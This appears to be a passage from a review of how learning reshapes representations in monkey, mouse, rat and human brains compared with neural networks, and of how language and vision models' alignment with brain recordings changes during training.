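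| Correlation with an ideal "same object or different object" dissimilarity matrix | 0.079 | 0.112 | 41% |
| Linear decoding of the object (d′) | 2.70 | 3.31 | 23% |

The 63 percent increase in selectivity is small in absolute terms. Selectivity is (D − S)/(D + S), where D is the average difference between a site's responses to images of different objects and S is the average difference for images of the same object. At a score of 0.029, D is 6 percent larger than S, and at 0.048 it is 10 percent larger. The improvement in decoding corresponds to a rise from about 91 to 95 percent correct, again assuming equal errors.

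A decoder trained on the object labels could match the trained monkeys' performance using IT activity from untrained monkeys, though it needed about twice as many recording sites as it did with activity from trained monkeys. The untrained monkeys had not learned such a readout themselves. Training therefore changed IT, but much less than it changed behaviour, which suggests that most of the learning took place in later regions.

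The change also seemed specific to the trained objects. Decoding was 48 percent better in one trained monkey than in one untrained monkey for the trained objects, and 12 percent better for ten new ones. Only the first difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence because there was only one animal per group.

### Training 660 networks

Sörensen and colleagues represented the untrained brain with 13 image networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. In each network, they found the layer that best predicted the untrained monkeys' IT responses. They worked out how many units from that layer carried as much decodable information as one recording site. Two networks failed this step because even the largest samples of units carried too little information.

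The team trained the other 11 networks on the monkeys' 800 training images, using three methods and 20 combinations of settings for each. In the first method, they replaced the output layer with a random one and adjusted all the weights together. In the second, they fitted the new output layer first and then adjusted the rest of the network. In the third, they gave feedback only about the correct object and one randomly chosen alternative, as in the monkeys' task.

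Of the resulting 660 networks, 208 performed about as well as the trained monkeys. A network matched the monkeys on a measure if its change fell within the monkeys' 95 percent interval. Of the 208, 80 percent matched the change in selectivity, 61 percent the change in object structure and 36 percent the change in decoding. Only 59 matched all three. The intervals were fairly wide. For decoding, the interval for the difference between trained and untrained monkeys ran from 0.40 to 0.81.

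All three training methods produced matching networks at similar rates. Networks with the ResNet design did better than older designs, while learning from photographs without labels gave no general advantage. The clouds of responses to each object stayed about the same size in the 59 matching networks and grew in networks that matched fewer measures. Networks given the most realistic feedback reached the right average performance, but the images that were difficult for them were unexpectedly less like those that were difficult for the monkeys.

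The team then examined properties that it had not used to select the networks. The 59 networks predicted that IT would carry more information about an object's position and size, even though the monkeys did not have to report either. In the recordings, decoding improved by about 20 percent for vertical and horizontal position, 34 percent for distance from the centre of gaze and 50 percent for size. It did not improve reliably for rotation, which the networks had also predicted. They were also right that IT activity would better indicate which images the monkeys found hard (the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.56). Networks that had matched fewer of the original measures generally made worse predictions about the properties that changed. These tests used recordings from the same six monkeys, so correct predictions about new animals would be stronger evidence.

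According to the McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain*, most of the change that let the model learn happened outside its IT layer. This is partly because the researchers gave every network a new output layer that had to learn the eight objects. They did not record from the regions that receive signals from IT, so they could not check where the corresponding change happens in monkeys.

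### Comparing different animals

Sörensen and colleagues recorded no monkey both before and after training, because it is difficult to record stably from the same sites for long enough to follow learning. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect differences between individual monkeys rather than training. But the groups differed more than individual variation would predict on all three measures, with the weakest evidence for object structure (p = 0.041).

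Recording began six to eight months after training ended, so the results cannot show when IT changed, or whether larger changes appeared early and then faded. The study also had no group that saw the training images equally often without learning the task. Zhong and colleagues found that exposure alone changed the visual cortex of mice, so some of the difference in IT could come from familiarity. A future study could separate some of these possibilities by recording the same monkeys from the first day, as Wang and colleagues did in TE and TEO, and training networks on the same sequence of images.

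### What a match with gradient descent means

All three training methods used gradient descent, so the comparison doesn't show whether another learning rule would match the monkeys equally well or better. Cao and colleagues showed that many learning rules can reduce error to zero in a simple network. Some of these rules might also moderately increase object information in a layer just before the readout. Fifty-nine networks with different architectures and settings all passed the test, which also suggests that it cannot identify one mechanism.

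Sörensen and colleagues use gradient descent to calculate how a layered system should change to get better at a task. A brain might reach a similar result using only information available at each synapse and delayed, infrequent feedback. Their findings support the view that IT changes in ways that improve performance on the task, but do not show how its synapses produce these changes.

Two learning rules that lead to the same final state may respond differently to a change in the order of training. *Curriculum learning as a tool to uncover learning principles in the brain* tests this idea in recurrent networks on common neuroscience tasks. Some networks learned from target outputs and others from a loss that depended on their internal representations. Changing the order of training could distinguish these two ways of learning, which suggests that experimenters could use the same method to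 test learning rules in animals.

### Training order in mice and networks

The order of training can affect people and networks in similar ways. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, 200 people learned a perceptual decision task. Gradually increasing the difficulty worked better than fixed or random difficulty. A sequence designed to slow learning in a simple network also slowed learning in people.

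*Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* (Bowler, Azhar and colleagues, 2025) compared networks and mice in more detail. The study was published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 (University of Utah Health, *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning*, 2026). The mice smelled the same odour twice, with a fixed gap in between, and each presentation was either short (two seconds) or long (five seconds). Licking after the second odour brought water if the two durations differed, but the mouse had to refrain from licking if both were short.

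Mice need simpler training before they can learn this task. In the usual preliminary stage, they receive short–long and long–short trials but no short–short ones. Recurrent networks of 128 units received the same kind of preliminary training for 300 of their 1,000 blocks. Some other networks trained on the full task throughout, and others received only one type of trial in the preliminary stage.

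| Preliminary trials | Networks on the full task | Mice on the full task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Often respond too early, after a long first odour | No such group |
| Short–long and long–short | Learn the task | Learn the task |
| Short–long only | Respond after any long odour | Lick after any long odour |
| Long–short only | Some learn the task, others do not | No such group |

The researchers used the networks to predict how mice trained only on short–long trials would behave, then tested the prediction. These mice continued to lick after any long odour, which was correct on 75 percent of trials but wrong on every long–short trial. They had practised with the equipment, the two-odour sequence and part of the real task, but this did not help them find the full solution.

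The networks' activity suggests why. In networks with both types of preliminary trial, activity moved round a closed loop while the odour was off. When the odour came on, activity left the loop and moved towards a fixed point, a state where it would settle if the odour continued. The network responded as activity returned to the loop, provided the first odour had left it in a suitable state. In networks without preliminary training, activity drifted towards a response while the odour was on and away from it while the odour was off, so a long first odour could trigger a response too soon.

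Networks with the loop represented elapsed time similarly across types of trial, so a decoder trained to read time on one type also worked on another. The researchers found a similar pattern in the medial entorhinal cortex of mice, a region involved in navigation and timing. In mice with the usual preliminary training, time decoders carried over better between types of trial, and activity was lower-dimensional, than in mice that had started with short–long trials only.

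The networks that had learned the task also predicted how mice would respond on new kinds of trials. These networks responded after two long odours, two medium ones and even a single ten-second odour, although the intended rule called for no response to two equal durations. Trained mice, tested on these trials without reward, licked on all three. An earlier model of mouse behaviour had already predicted the response to two long odours, but the response to a single odour was more surprising because every training trial had contained two.

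The behavioural predictions are better supported than the proposed neural mechanism. To compare dimensionality, the researchers pooled neurons across mice and divided each pool into four parts. Those parts are not independent animals, so the small p-value (0.003) does not reflect variation between mice. The recordings also began after preliminary training, so they cannot show when a loop forms in mice, if one does. The networks learned by gradient descent, and the researchers did not test a more biologically realistic learning rule.

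### Preliminary tasks as a substitute for earlier experience

An animal also brings skills to an experiment that its experimenters never taught it. Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, tried to give recurrent networks such skills. In their task, a rat learns how large a reward is but not when it will arrive. The rat can wait or give up and start a new trial, and on some trials no reward comes. Rewards are generally low in some blocks of trials, high in others and mixed in the rest, and no signal marks the change between blocks.

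The best waiting time in their model is

t* = λ(log Rp − log R̄λ),

where λ is the average delay, R the size of the offered reward, p the probability that it will come, and R̄ the average reward per unit of time in the current block. If the average delay is 2.5 seconds, doubling R̄ shortens the best wait by 2.5 × log 2, or about 1.7 seconds. Rats also wait less for the same reward in a high block than in a low one, which suggests that they work out which kind of block they are in.

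Before training networks on the main task, the researchers put them through a "kindergarten" of four simpler skills: remembering a stimulus, counting time, adding up evidence, and inferring a hidden state. The networks then went through the same kind of step-by-step training as the rats. Only networks with kindergarten training waited less in high blocks. Networks that had only the rats' training stages ignored the blocks or waited longer in high ones, and practice on irrelevant tasks did not help.

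The number of fixed points and similar features in the networks' activity grew mainly during kindergarten, and later training refined them. The final version's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Kindergarten for AI*, describes these features as slow dynamics that support both inference and decisions about value.

This does not show that rats learn the same four skills early in life. The researchers chose the skills by analysing the task, and kindergarten included direct training in identifying the hidden block. The networks also kept practising the kindergarten tasks during the main task, so the benefit did not come from the order of training alone. The researchers compared the networks with the rats' behaviour and left the predicted neural dynamics to be tested with future recordings.

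In *Shaping Sequence Attractor Schema in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chu, Hong and colleagues trained networks in the same stages as the rats in Zhou and colleagues' orbitofrontal experiment, and compared the networks directly with the neural recordings. The networks first learned which single odours brought a reward, then sequences of the same odours, and finally five new problems with different odours but the same structure. They learned successive problems faster and their activity became lower-dimensional, as in the rats.

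The networks' dissimilarity matrix correlated at over 0.9 with the one from the rats. The correlation was much lower for networks that trained on the sequences from the start. This is evidence that the stages affect the final representation, not just the speed of learning. It doesn't show that the intermediate representations matched, because the matrices came from late in learning. The two groups of networks also differed in both the content and the order of their training, because the first stage required networks to identify each odour as well as predict its reward.

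### Early deprivation

Deprivation experiments remove some of the learner's normal experience. A critical period is a time early in life when a sensory deficit can permanently impair a skill. Kittens that cannot see properly during this period have lasting problems with visual acuity, and young songbirds need to learn their song during a similar period. Biologists usually attribute critical periods to chemical changes that reduce the brain's plasticity with age.

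*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported a similar effect in artificial networks, which have no such chemistry. If the researchers introduced a sensory deficit early in training and removed it too late, the network stayed impaired no matter how long it trained afterwards. Networks were most sensitive to a deficit during the phase when accuracy normally rose fastest.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same kind of sensitivity in networks without nonlinear units. These networks had several input pathways, which can represent the two eyes. Early deficits did the most damage, and their effects were greater in deeper networks.

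The equations for learning a single mode show how this can happen. Suppose two pathways carry the same signal, each through two layers of weights, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts that they contribute to the output. The network needs a total of s. When both pathways are active,

τ da₁/dt = 2a₁(s − a₁ − a₂) and τ da₂/dt = 2a₂(s − a₁ − a₂).

Both pathways grow at the same proportional rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. If pathway 2 is temporarily inactive, pathway 1 grows larger and stays larger after pathway 2 becomes active again. With only one layer, the factors 2a₁ and 2a₂ disappear, and the pathways share any remaining growth equally. The table shows pathway 2's contribution to the final output when s is 1 and each two-layer pathway starts at 0.01.

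| When pathway 2 is silent | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% |
| From the start until pathway 1 reaches 0.1 | 9% | 45% |
| From the start until pathway 1 reaches 1 | 1% | 0% |
| After both have reached 0.5, until pathway 1 reaches 1 | 33% | 25% |

Briefly silencing pathway 2 early in learning therefore does far more damage in the two-layer network. With more than two layers, the stronger pathway's lead grows instead of staying constant. Silencing pathway 2 after learning does less harm because the pathway is already strong. In every case the network performs perfectly when both pathways are active, so the damage shows only when pathway 2 works alone, as when a person covers their stronger eye.

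The network results show that a critical period can arise from depth and competition for the same task. In animals, chemical changes could also contribute. Researchers could try to distinguish the two causes by comparing how much recovery depends on age and how much on what the animal has already learned, since only prior learning matters in the simple network.

### Monkeys, people and partly trained networks

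Two learners may also differ because they have reached different stages of learning. Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023), in *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, tested whether this explains why monkeys and people differ in a memory task. The learner sees four pictures and must say whether the last matches the first. Sometimes the last picture matches the second or third instead, and the correct answer is "no".

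Monkeys made more mistakes when the matching picture had come second than when it had come third, whereas people were about equally likely to answer "yes" wrongly in both cases. Earlier researchers had interpreted the monkeys' pattern as a strategy based on how recently a picture had appeared. The networks first answered at random, then made errors like the monkeys', and finally like people's. A network with 25 units showed the monkey-like pattern after 20,000 training trials, when it was right about 78 percent of the time, and the human-like pattern after 50,000.

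However, the partly trained networks' errors depended on which picture came first, so the networks were not judging how recently a picture had appeared. With the pictures numbered 1 to 5, on trials where picture 1 came second and last, 68 percent of the errors came when the sequence began with picture 2 and only 0.3 percent when it began with picture 5. A strategy based only on recency would have spread the errors evenly over the four possible first pictures, with 25 percent each. The networks' activity for sequences beginning with pictures 1 and 2 overlapped, so they confused those sequences.

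Activity encoded the first picture along one direction and the second along another. The average angle between these directions was 38.5 degrees after 20,000 trials and 61.5 degrees after 50,000. As the angle widened, the second picture interfered less with the memory of the first. The first set of networks received the pictures as numbers, so picture 1 was more similar to picture 2 than to picture 5. Networks that received five equally different inputs still developed the monkey-like pattern overall, but the pairs of pictures they confused varied from network to network.

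Tsuda and colleagues suggest that monkeys and people may be at different points in the same course of learning. Monkeys train for months, while people can follow instructions and begin within a day, so the difference can't simply be that the monkeys have had less practice. Monkeys and people also performed about equally well in most versions of the task, whereas the networks' error pattern changed as their accuracy improved. Researchers could test the suggestion by checking whether a monkey's errors depend on which picture came first. If the errors are spread evenly, the monkey is probably using recency after all.

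### Evolution and the starting weights

Networks that have learned from photographs may still be a poor substitute for an animal that evolved to learn. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) simulated evolution in networks trained on a task much like the one with the canary, salmon, oak and rose. In each generation, every network trained briefly by gradient descent. The networks that performed best after training passed on their starting weights, with small random changes, rather than their trained weights. Selection therefore favoured starting weights from which a network could learn quickly.

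Before training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than their ancestors, but after 4,000 generations they learned it in 148 epochs, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. In the experiments with a compressed artificial genome, by contrast, inherited weights improved starting performance but did not speed up learning. One possible reason for the difference is that Midler and Pan Vazquez selected networks for their performance after learning.

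Evolution also changed the course of learning. Networks without evolution learned broad distinctions before fine ones, as expected. After some evolution, the two broadest levels of the hierarchy separated at the same time. In late generations, the distances at all levels stayed nearly constant during training. An animal that does not learn broad distinctions first could therefore still be learning by something like gradient descent, but from a different starting point.

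Evolution in the simulation is more specific than in nature, because the networks evolved on the same small set of facts that they later learned. Monkeys trained to sort images of chairs and planes have no such evolutionary history with the task. The reported spread in training time for the evolved networks was zero, which suggests that the figure of 148 comes from training a single network repeatedly. A more realistic experiment would evolve networks on many related tasks and then test them on a new one. It would also repeat the evolution several times independently to show which effects on learning recur.

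## How a model's resemblance to the brain changes during training

Brain alignment is how well a model's activity matches or predicts recorded brain activity. Most studies of it use existing recordings from adults who looked at pictures or listened to a story, and do not train any people or animals. Researchers run the same pictures or words through each checkpoint of a model and calculate an alignment score for each one.

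In this design, the model changes over training while the adult brain data stay fixed. A rising similarity curve shows when the model comes to resemble an adult brain, but not whether children's brains pass through the same stages. An early checkpoint may match adults poorly because it resembles a young child's brain, or because it doesn't resemble a human brain at any age.

Researchers calculate the score in two main ways. The first fits a linear map, usually with a penalty on large weights, to predict brain responses from the model's activity. The score is then the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new stimuli. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies of language models and found that 22 used this method. The second compares the arrangement of stimuli in the model directly with the arrangement in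 the brain, using RSA or CKA. The two methods can disagree about the same network because a fitted map can rely on a few useful units and ignore the rest, while RSA and CKA count them all.

Untrained networks often score above zero on measures of similarity to the brain, so only the change from that score can come from learning. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) therefore argues that every comparison needs an untrained baseline with the same architecture. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and others that used such a control for language models. With the control, larger models no longer matched the brain better than smaller ones, and the part of the match that came from training may even have been smaller in larger models.

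### Language models and photographs

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through training. The brain data came from four people who had viewed thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner, and the models received a written caption for each photograph. The team used a form of CKA to compare the models' activity at the last token with activity in 180 brain regions, then averaged the scores of the best-matching 5 percent of regions.

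Alignment with the brain began to rise after about 1 percent of training and levelled off at about 10 percent. Scores on two tests, of text prediction and of common sense about physical objects, reached half their maximum only after about 10 percent. In image networks, alignment reached 85 percent of its maximum within the first 20 percent of training, while accuracy started to improve later and rose more gradually. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to higher ability.

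Whether performance or brain alignment levels off first depends on which abilities the researchers test. For Pythia, 1 percent of training is about 3 billion tokens and 10 percent is about 30 billion. Bayazit and colleagues found that a Pythia model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement had passed 90 percent by 4 billion tokens. If Shen and colleagues had used that test, performance would have levelled off long before alignment did.

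Two scores can also rise at different times when neither depends on the other. Suppose a single quantity x grows from 0 to 1 during training, alignment equals 1 − (1 − x)³ and the task score equals x³. When x is 0.5, alignment has reached 88 percent of its final value and the task score only 13 percent. Any measure that levels off early will seem to lead in this way. The correlations between alignment and performance over training, which ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 in the Pythia models, are also weak evidence that one depends on the other, because two quantities that both rise and level off will usually correlate.

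The use of captions also limits the conclusion. The people in the scanner were looking at photographs, not reading, so a model can score well by arranging captions according to the objects and scenes they mention, which takes little grammar or reasoning. The early plateau may therefore mean only that Pythia learns early which everyday words are related.

There were only four participants, but one unusual person is unlikely to have produced the result, because the patterns of alignment across models correlated at 0.997 or more between any two participants. However, the same models went into all four comparisons, so this agreement could largely reflect differences between the models.

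Alignment also kept changing in some layers during the plateau. In the middle layers, it rose until about 10 percent of training and then fell moderately, while in the deepest layers it kept rising for longer.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests the stepping-stone idea more directly, using models altered to match brain recordings poorly while still being able to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tests than control models that kept their alignment, and models tuned towards the brain recordings did better. Compared with timing, this is better evidence that alignment and linguistic ability depend on shared information. It doesn't show whether alignment has to come first during training. Removing the match may also remove linguistic information that would be useful whether or not brains contain it.

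### Grammar before knowledge and reasoning

Other studies used brain recordings from people processing language. They rely on a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to achieve things in the world. Choosing "the keys are" over "the keys is" requires formal competence, while solving a word problem also requires functional competence.

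In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tracked both kinds of competence alongside brain alignment. They tested 34 checkpoints across eight model sizes on five sets of brain recordings. Alignment rose first, then formal competence, and later functional competence. Alignment was more closely related to formal than to functional competence, and the team concluded that formal aspects of language are the best model of the human language network, the set of brain areas specialised for language. Since alignment also rose first here, the captions cannot be the only reason for the early rise that Shen and colleagues found. However, the later tests in Shen and colleagues' study draw on knowledge and reasoning, which seem less closely related to alignment.

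Models also seem to need less data to align with the brain than to acquire other abilities. In a 2024 study reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain recordings almost as well as models trained on billions. The match did not improve as models got better at predicting words beyond that point.

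A model trained on a small collection of text can go through it many times, so the amount of text alone doesn't determine how much the model learns. It would therefore be wrong to infer that a large model is fully aligned with the brain after its first 100 million words. Pythia reaches that point at around step 60, when its learning rate is still rising and its accuracy at choosing between singular and plural verbs is about chance.

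### Left and right hemispheres

In most people the left hemisphere is dominant for language, yet early language models predicted activity in both hemispheres about equally well. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations*, asked when during training a model starts to predict the left side better. They used ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and fMRI recordings averaged across 49 English speakers who listened to *The Little Prince*. At each checkpoint, they fitted a linear map from the model's representations to each voxel's activity, then subtracted the average prediction score on the right from the average on the left.

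The difference increased abruptly at around 10 billion tokens of training. The model's scores on two grammar tests rose over the same period, and between 5 and 13 billion tokens it began to write well-formed sentences. Its scores on arithmetic, school science and common sense improved later. It learned to match nested brackets, which also follow a kind of grammar, much earlier. Two Pythia models gave similar results. In the cerebellum, where the right side is more specialised for language, the asymmetry was reversed and emerged at the same time.

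The strongest evidence comes from French and Chinese. The model had seen little text in either language, so it learned their grammar later than it learned English grammar. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used brain recordings from French and Chinese speakers, the asymmetry also appeared later. If it depended only on the number of training steps, it would have appeared at the same checkpoints in all three languages.

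The timing is still approximate, because each checkpoint came about 2.5 times as far into training as the one before. Grammar could have improved well before or after the asymmetry appeared, within one of these gaps. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also warn against attributing the whole match to grammar. They cite work in which changing the meaning of sentences reduced the match more than changing the word order did.

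This result complicates the idea that alignment with the brain is a step toward ability. The overall alignment score rises before grammatical ability does, but the asymmetry between hemispheres, which can be computed from the same recordings and fitted maps, rises at the same time as grammatical ability. So whether the brain measure rises first depends on which brain measure and which test of ability are used.

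### From sensory to prefrontal regions

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) followed DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, during training. The largest version has 7 billion weights and trained on 1.7 billion images. The study compared the model with fMRI recordings from eight adults and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and has much finer time resolution than fMRI.

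A score's half-time is the point in training when the score reaches half its final value. The average fMRI score reached this point about 2 percent of the way through training. Half-times were shorter for early visual areas such as V1 than for prefrontal areas. Across 15 regions, half-time correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. In the MEG data, the model matched the brain's early responses to an image sooner in training than the late ones.

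Half-times also correlated with properties of the cortex. They were longer in regions that expand more between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88), in thicker regions (0.77) and in regions that respond more slowly (0.71). They were shorter in regions with more myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres (−0.85). Raugel and colleagues suggest that a model's training may reproduce part of the course of human development.

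These correlations are not fully independent, because all four properties tend to change together between sensory and association areas. Any measure that differs between those two kinds of region will probably correlate with all four. A region's surface growth is also not the same as the development of its representations.

Half-time also has the weakness that it depends on the untrained model's score, which averaged 0.03, a third of the final 0.09. Suppose the untrained network has a third of its final score in region A and none in region B, and the remaining gap shrinks as e^(−t/τ) in both. Region A reaches half its final score at 0.29τ and region B at 0.69τ, even though learning closes both gaps at the same rate. Measuring the time to the halfway point between the untrained and final scores would avoid this. Without that correction, part of V1's early lead could come from the architecture.

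Experiments that varied the training images provide clearer evidence that learning matters. Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical models, one on 10 million ordinary photographs, one on 10 million satellite pictures and one on 10 million microscope images of cells. Training improved all three models' match with the brain, but the model trained on ordinary photographs matched it best, even in V1.

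### A reported decline in early visual cortex

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) seemed to find the opposite in much smaller networks. Leutenegger trained networks with three convolutional blocks on 8,000 small labelled photographs, using four learning rules: backpropagation (the standard way of calculating gradients), feedback alignment, predictive coding (in which each layer learns from its errors in predicting the layer below) and a rule based on the relative timing of spikes. He compared eight checkpoints with fMRI recordings of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects.

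In the original results from May 2026, one pass through the training images lowered the match with V1 by 25 to 90 percent, and backpropagation lowered it the most. In August, Leutenegger reported that a coding error had applied different normalisation to two of the learning rules during testing, which hid the change the study was meant to measure. After the correction, predictive coding reduced the match more than backpropagation did, so the original ranking of learning rules no longer holds.

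The decline also depended on the analysis. The networks had been trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the original tests used images 224 pixels wide. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger tested the corrected networks at both sizes. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger then varied how the analysis normalised the data. The table gives the results for backpropagation.

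| Analysis | Match with V1 |
|---|---|
| RSA, 224 pixels | Falls from 0.053 to 0.012 in the first epoch, then recovers to 0.023 |
| RSA, 32 pixels | Ends where it began |
| RSA, 224 pixels, with the network's units standardised | Trained network ahead of the untrained one by 0.011 |
| Fitted linear map, 224 pixels | Trained network ahead in two datasets |

Normalisation matters because each voxel has its own typical level of response. Suppose three voxels respond to an average picture with (6, 3, 0), and two particular pictures evoke (7, 1, 1) and (5, 5, −1). These patterns correlate at 0.5. After subtracting the average response, they become (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), which correlate at −1. Without this subtraction, the distances mostly reflect how strongly each picture drives V1 overall, which depends on the picture's contrast. Overall response strength dominates the untrained network's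 distances even more than the trained network's, which gives the untrained network its advantage. In a second dataset, leaving the average response in put the untrained network ahead by 0.116 in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength changed this difference to −0.009.

In these recordings, V1 is also a poor place to look for effects of learning. The brightness of each picture, expressed as a single number, matched the V1 distances about as well (0.054) as the best network did. With a fitted map, a simple description of brightness and contrast did better than every network.

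The decline under backpropagation is therefore not reliable, at least for the fully trained networks. Leutenegger has not repeated the normalisation tests on the intermediate checkpoints, so a temporary dip early in training is still possible. With feedback alignment and predictive coding, the match fell even at 32 pixels, by 0.021 and 0.025 respectively, although the first-layer weights under predictive coding hardly changed. Results were more consistent in the object-responsive lateral occipital region, where networks trained by backpropagation matched the brain better than untrained ones at both image sizes.

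Much of the conflict with Raugel and colleagues may come from the choice of measure. They used a fitted map, and with a fitted map Leutenegger's trained networks also match V1 better than untrained ones. The remaining differences could come from the training, since Leutenegger's networks were trained on 8,000 small labelled photographs and DINOv3 on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Applying both measures to the same DINOv3 checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

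### Recordings from children

Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that recordings from adults alone cannot show how alignment develops. They say data from infants and children are needed, and cite *Emergence of language in the developing brain* (2025), by Linnea Evanson and colleagues. That study uses recordings from young children through to adults. With such data, researchers can compare every checkpoint with every age group. The invented scores below illustrate two possible outcomes.

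| | Shared course: young children | Shared course: adults | General improvement: young children | General improvement: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If the model and the brain develop alike, early checkpoints should match young children best and late checkpoints should match adults best. If the model only gets better at representing language, late checkpoints will match people of all ages better than early ones do. Both cases would produce the same rise from 0.20 to 0.40 in a study of adults alone.

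Children's recordings are often noisier, which lowers every score in their column. In the second outcome, each of the children's scores is three quarters of the adults' score, as expected if the groups differed only in noise. Researchers therefore need to estimate how reliable the recordings are at each age. Low reliability can itself be a sign of immaturity, as in the infants whose lateral visual cortex responded inconsistently despite good signal quality. Studies that span early childhood to adulthood are also usually cross-sectional, so differences between the groups may not all come from age.

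### Adults learning a new language

Another approach is to record people while they learn. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, taught 102 adults an artificial language for describing moves in a board game. The language had 13 words and its own rules for word order and gender. Participants heard a phrase, judged whether it was grammatical and then saw whether they were right. They trained for seven days, but the team scanned them only on the first day.

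The team also trained small two-layer transformers on the language, one to predict the next word and another to classify phrases as grammatical or ungrammatical. The prediction model explained more of the differences in brain activity than the classifier did, even though the participants were doing the classification task. A third network learned to classify from rewards and reached 96 percent accuracy, but its representations did not significantly match the brain, so good performance on a task is not enough to make a network brain-like.

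The researchers chose four checkpoints from the models' training, separated by similar gains in accuracy. For each phrase, they subtracted the activity at one checkpoint from the activity at the next. They compared the distances between these changes with the distances between brain responses. In the prediction model, early changes matched sensory and movement areas best, while later changes more closely matched the language network and the default mode network, a group of association areas. The classification model showed a weaker and later shift, but its match with the brain is less certain because its brain maps from ten random seeds had an average correlation of only about 0.1, compared with almost 0.9 for the prediction model.

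This shift took place only in the model, because the researchers compared every stage of its training with the same first-day scans. The brain patterns that resembled the model's late changes were already there on the first day. The participants were native Mandarin speakers who had studied English, whereas the models started from random weights, so people learning a second or third language may not go through the model's sequence.

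The participants' judgements covered all seven days and could have shown how people's judgements changed over time, but the researchers averaged them into a single dissimilarity matrix for this comparison. They used the scans to predict how well each participant would do on new phrases on day seven. Predictions from early behaviour alone had a correlation of 0.27 with actual scores, and adding brain information related to the classification model raised this to 0.43. Adding information related to the prediction model did not significantly help. With a simpler regression, the two kinds of brain information performed almost equally (0.27 and 0.26), so the classification model's advantage may depend on the method.

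### Matching the time axes

Even with recordings from several ages or days, researchers have to decide which checkpoint corresponds to which stage of human learning. Suppose a model trains on 100 billion words and forms one kind of adult-like representation, A, after 1 billion words and another, B, after 10 billion. A child who hears 10 million words a year forms A at age 1 and B at age 10. The researchers follow children to age 20. The model reaches a certain grammar score after 20 billion words, and the child reaches it at age 4.

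| Time axis | Model | Child | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A, then B | A, then B | Same course |
| Ratio of the two times | 10 | 10 | Same course |
| Share of the whole period | 1% and 10% | 5% and 50% | The model develops earlier |
| Words processed | 1 billion and 10 billion | 10 million and 100 million | The model develops later |
| Equal grammar scores | A and B present | Only A present | The model is ahead on B |

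Grammar emerged at 10 billion tokens in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, but that is 0.25 percent of OLMo 2's main training run and 3 percent of Pythia's, which was shorter. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that alignment settles about 10 percent of the way through Pythia's training, but the same number of tokens would be about 1 percent of a run ten times as long. The choice of axis also affects how early a change appears. On a logarithmic plot from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, 10 billion is more than a quarter of the way across.

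Matching models and brains by amount of data requires deciding what counts as the same amount. DINOv3 reached half its final alignment with the brain after about 800 million images. A person making three glances a second would need more than eight years without sleep to see that many. Infants distinguish animate from inanimate things within two months, so they must learn from far fewer images, start with more structure, or learn more from a continuous view of the world than a network does from separate photographs.

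A child's age is an imperfect measure of learning. Two children of the same age may have heard very different amounts of language. The brain also matures as it learns, with the cortex growing and gaining myelin, while the architecture of most models stays fixed.

Matching learners by performance, as Yang and colleagues did when they spaced their checkpoints, puts learners of different speeds on a common scale. But it compresses everything a network learns while its score stays flat into a single point. Researchers also cannot use this scale to test whether representations change before performance does, because performance defines time on the scale. The learners may also reach different levels of performance. Yang and colleagues' classification model reached 100 percent accuracy, while the participants peaked at 79 percent, so the model's last stages had no human counterpart.

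The order of events is the safest thing to compare, since it does not require a common unit of time. *Language acquisition* (2023) set out to compare the order in which language models and children learn, using behaviour instead of brain recordings. It tested models on 96 probes of grammar and meaning throughout training and compared the results on some of these probes with the abilities of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. A shared order is only convincing if it includes enough events. Three events fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and six events one time in 720. The 15 brain regions that Raugel and colleagues ranked by half-time would therefore make a demanding test, if recordings from children could show the order in which the same regions develop.
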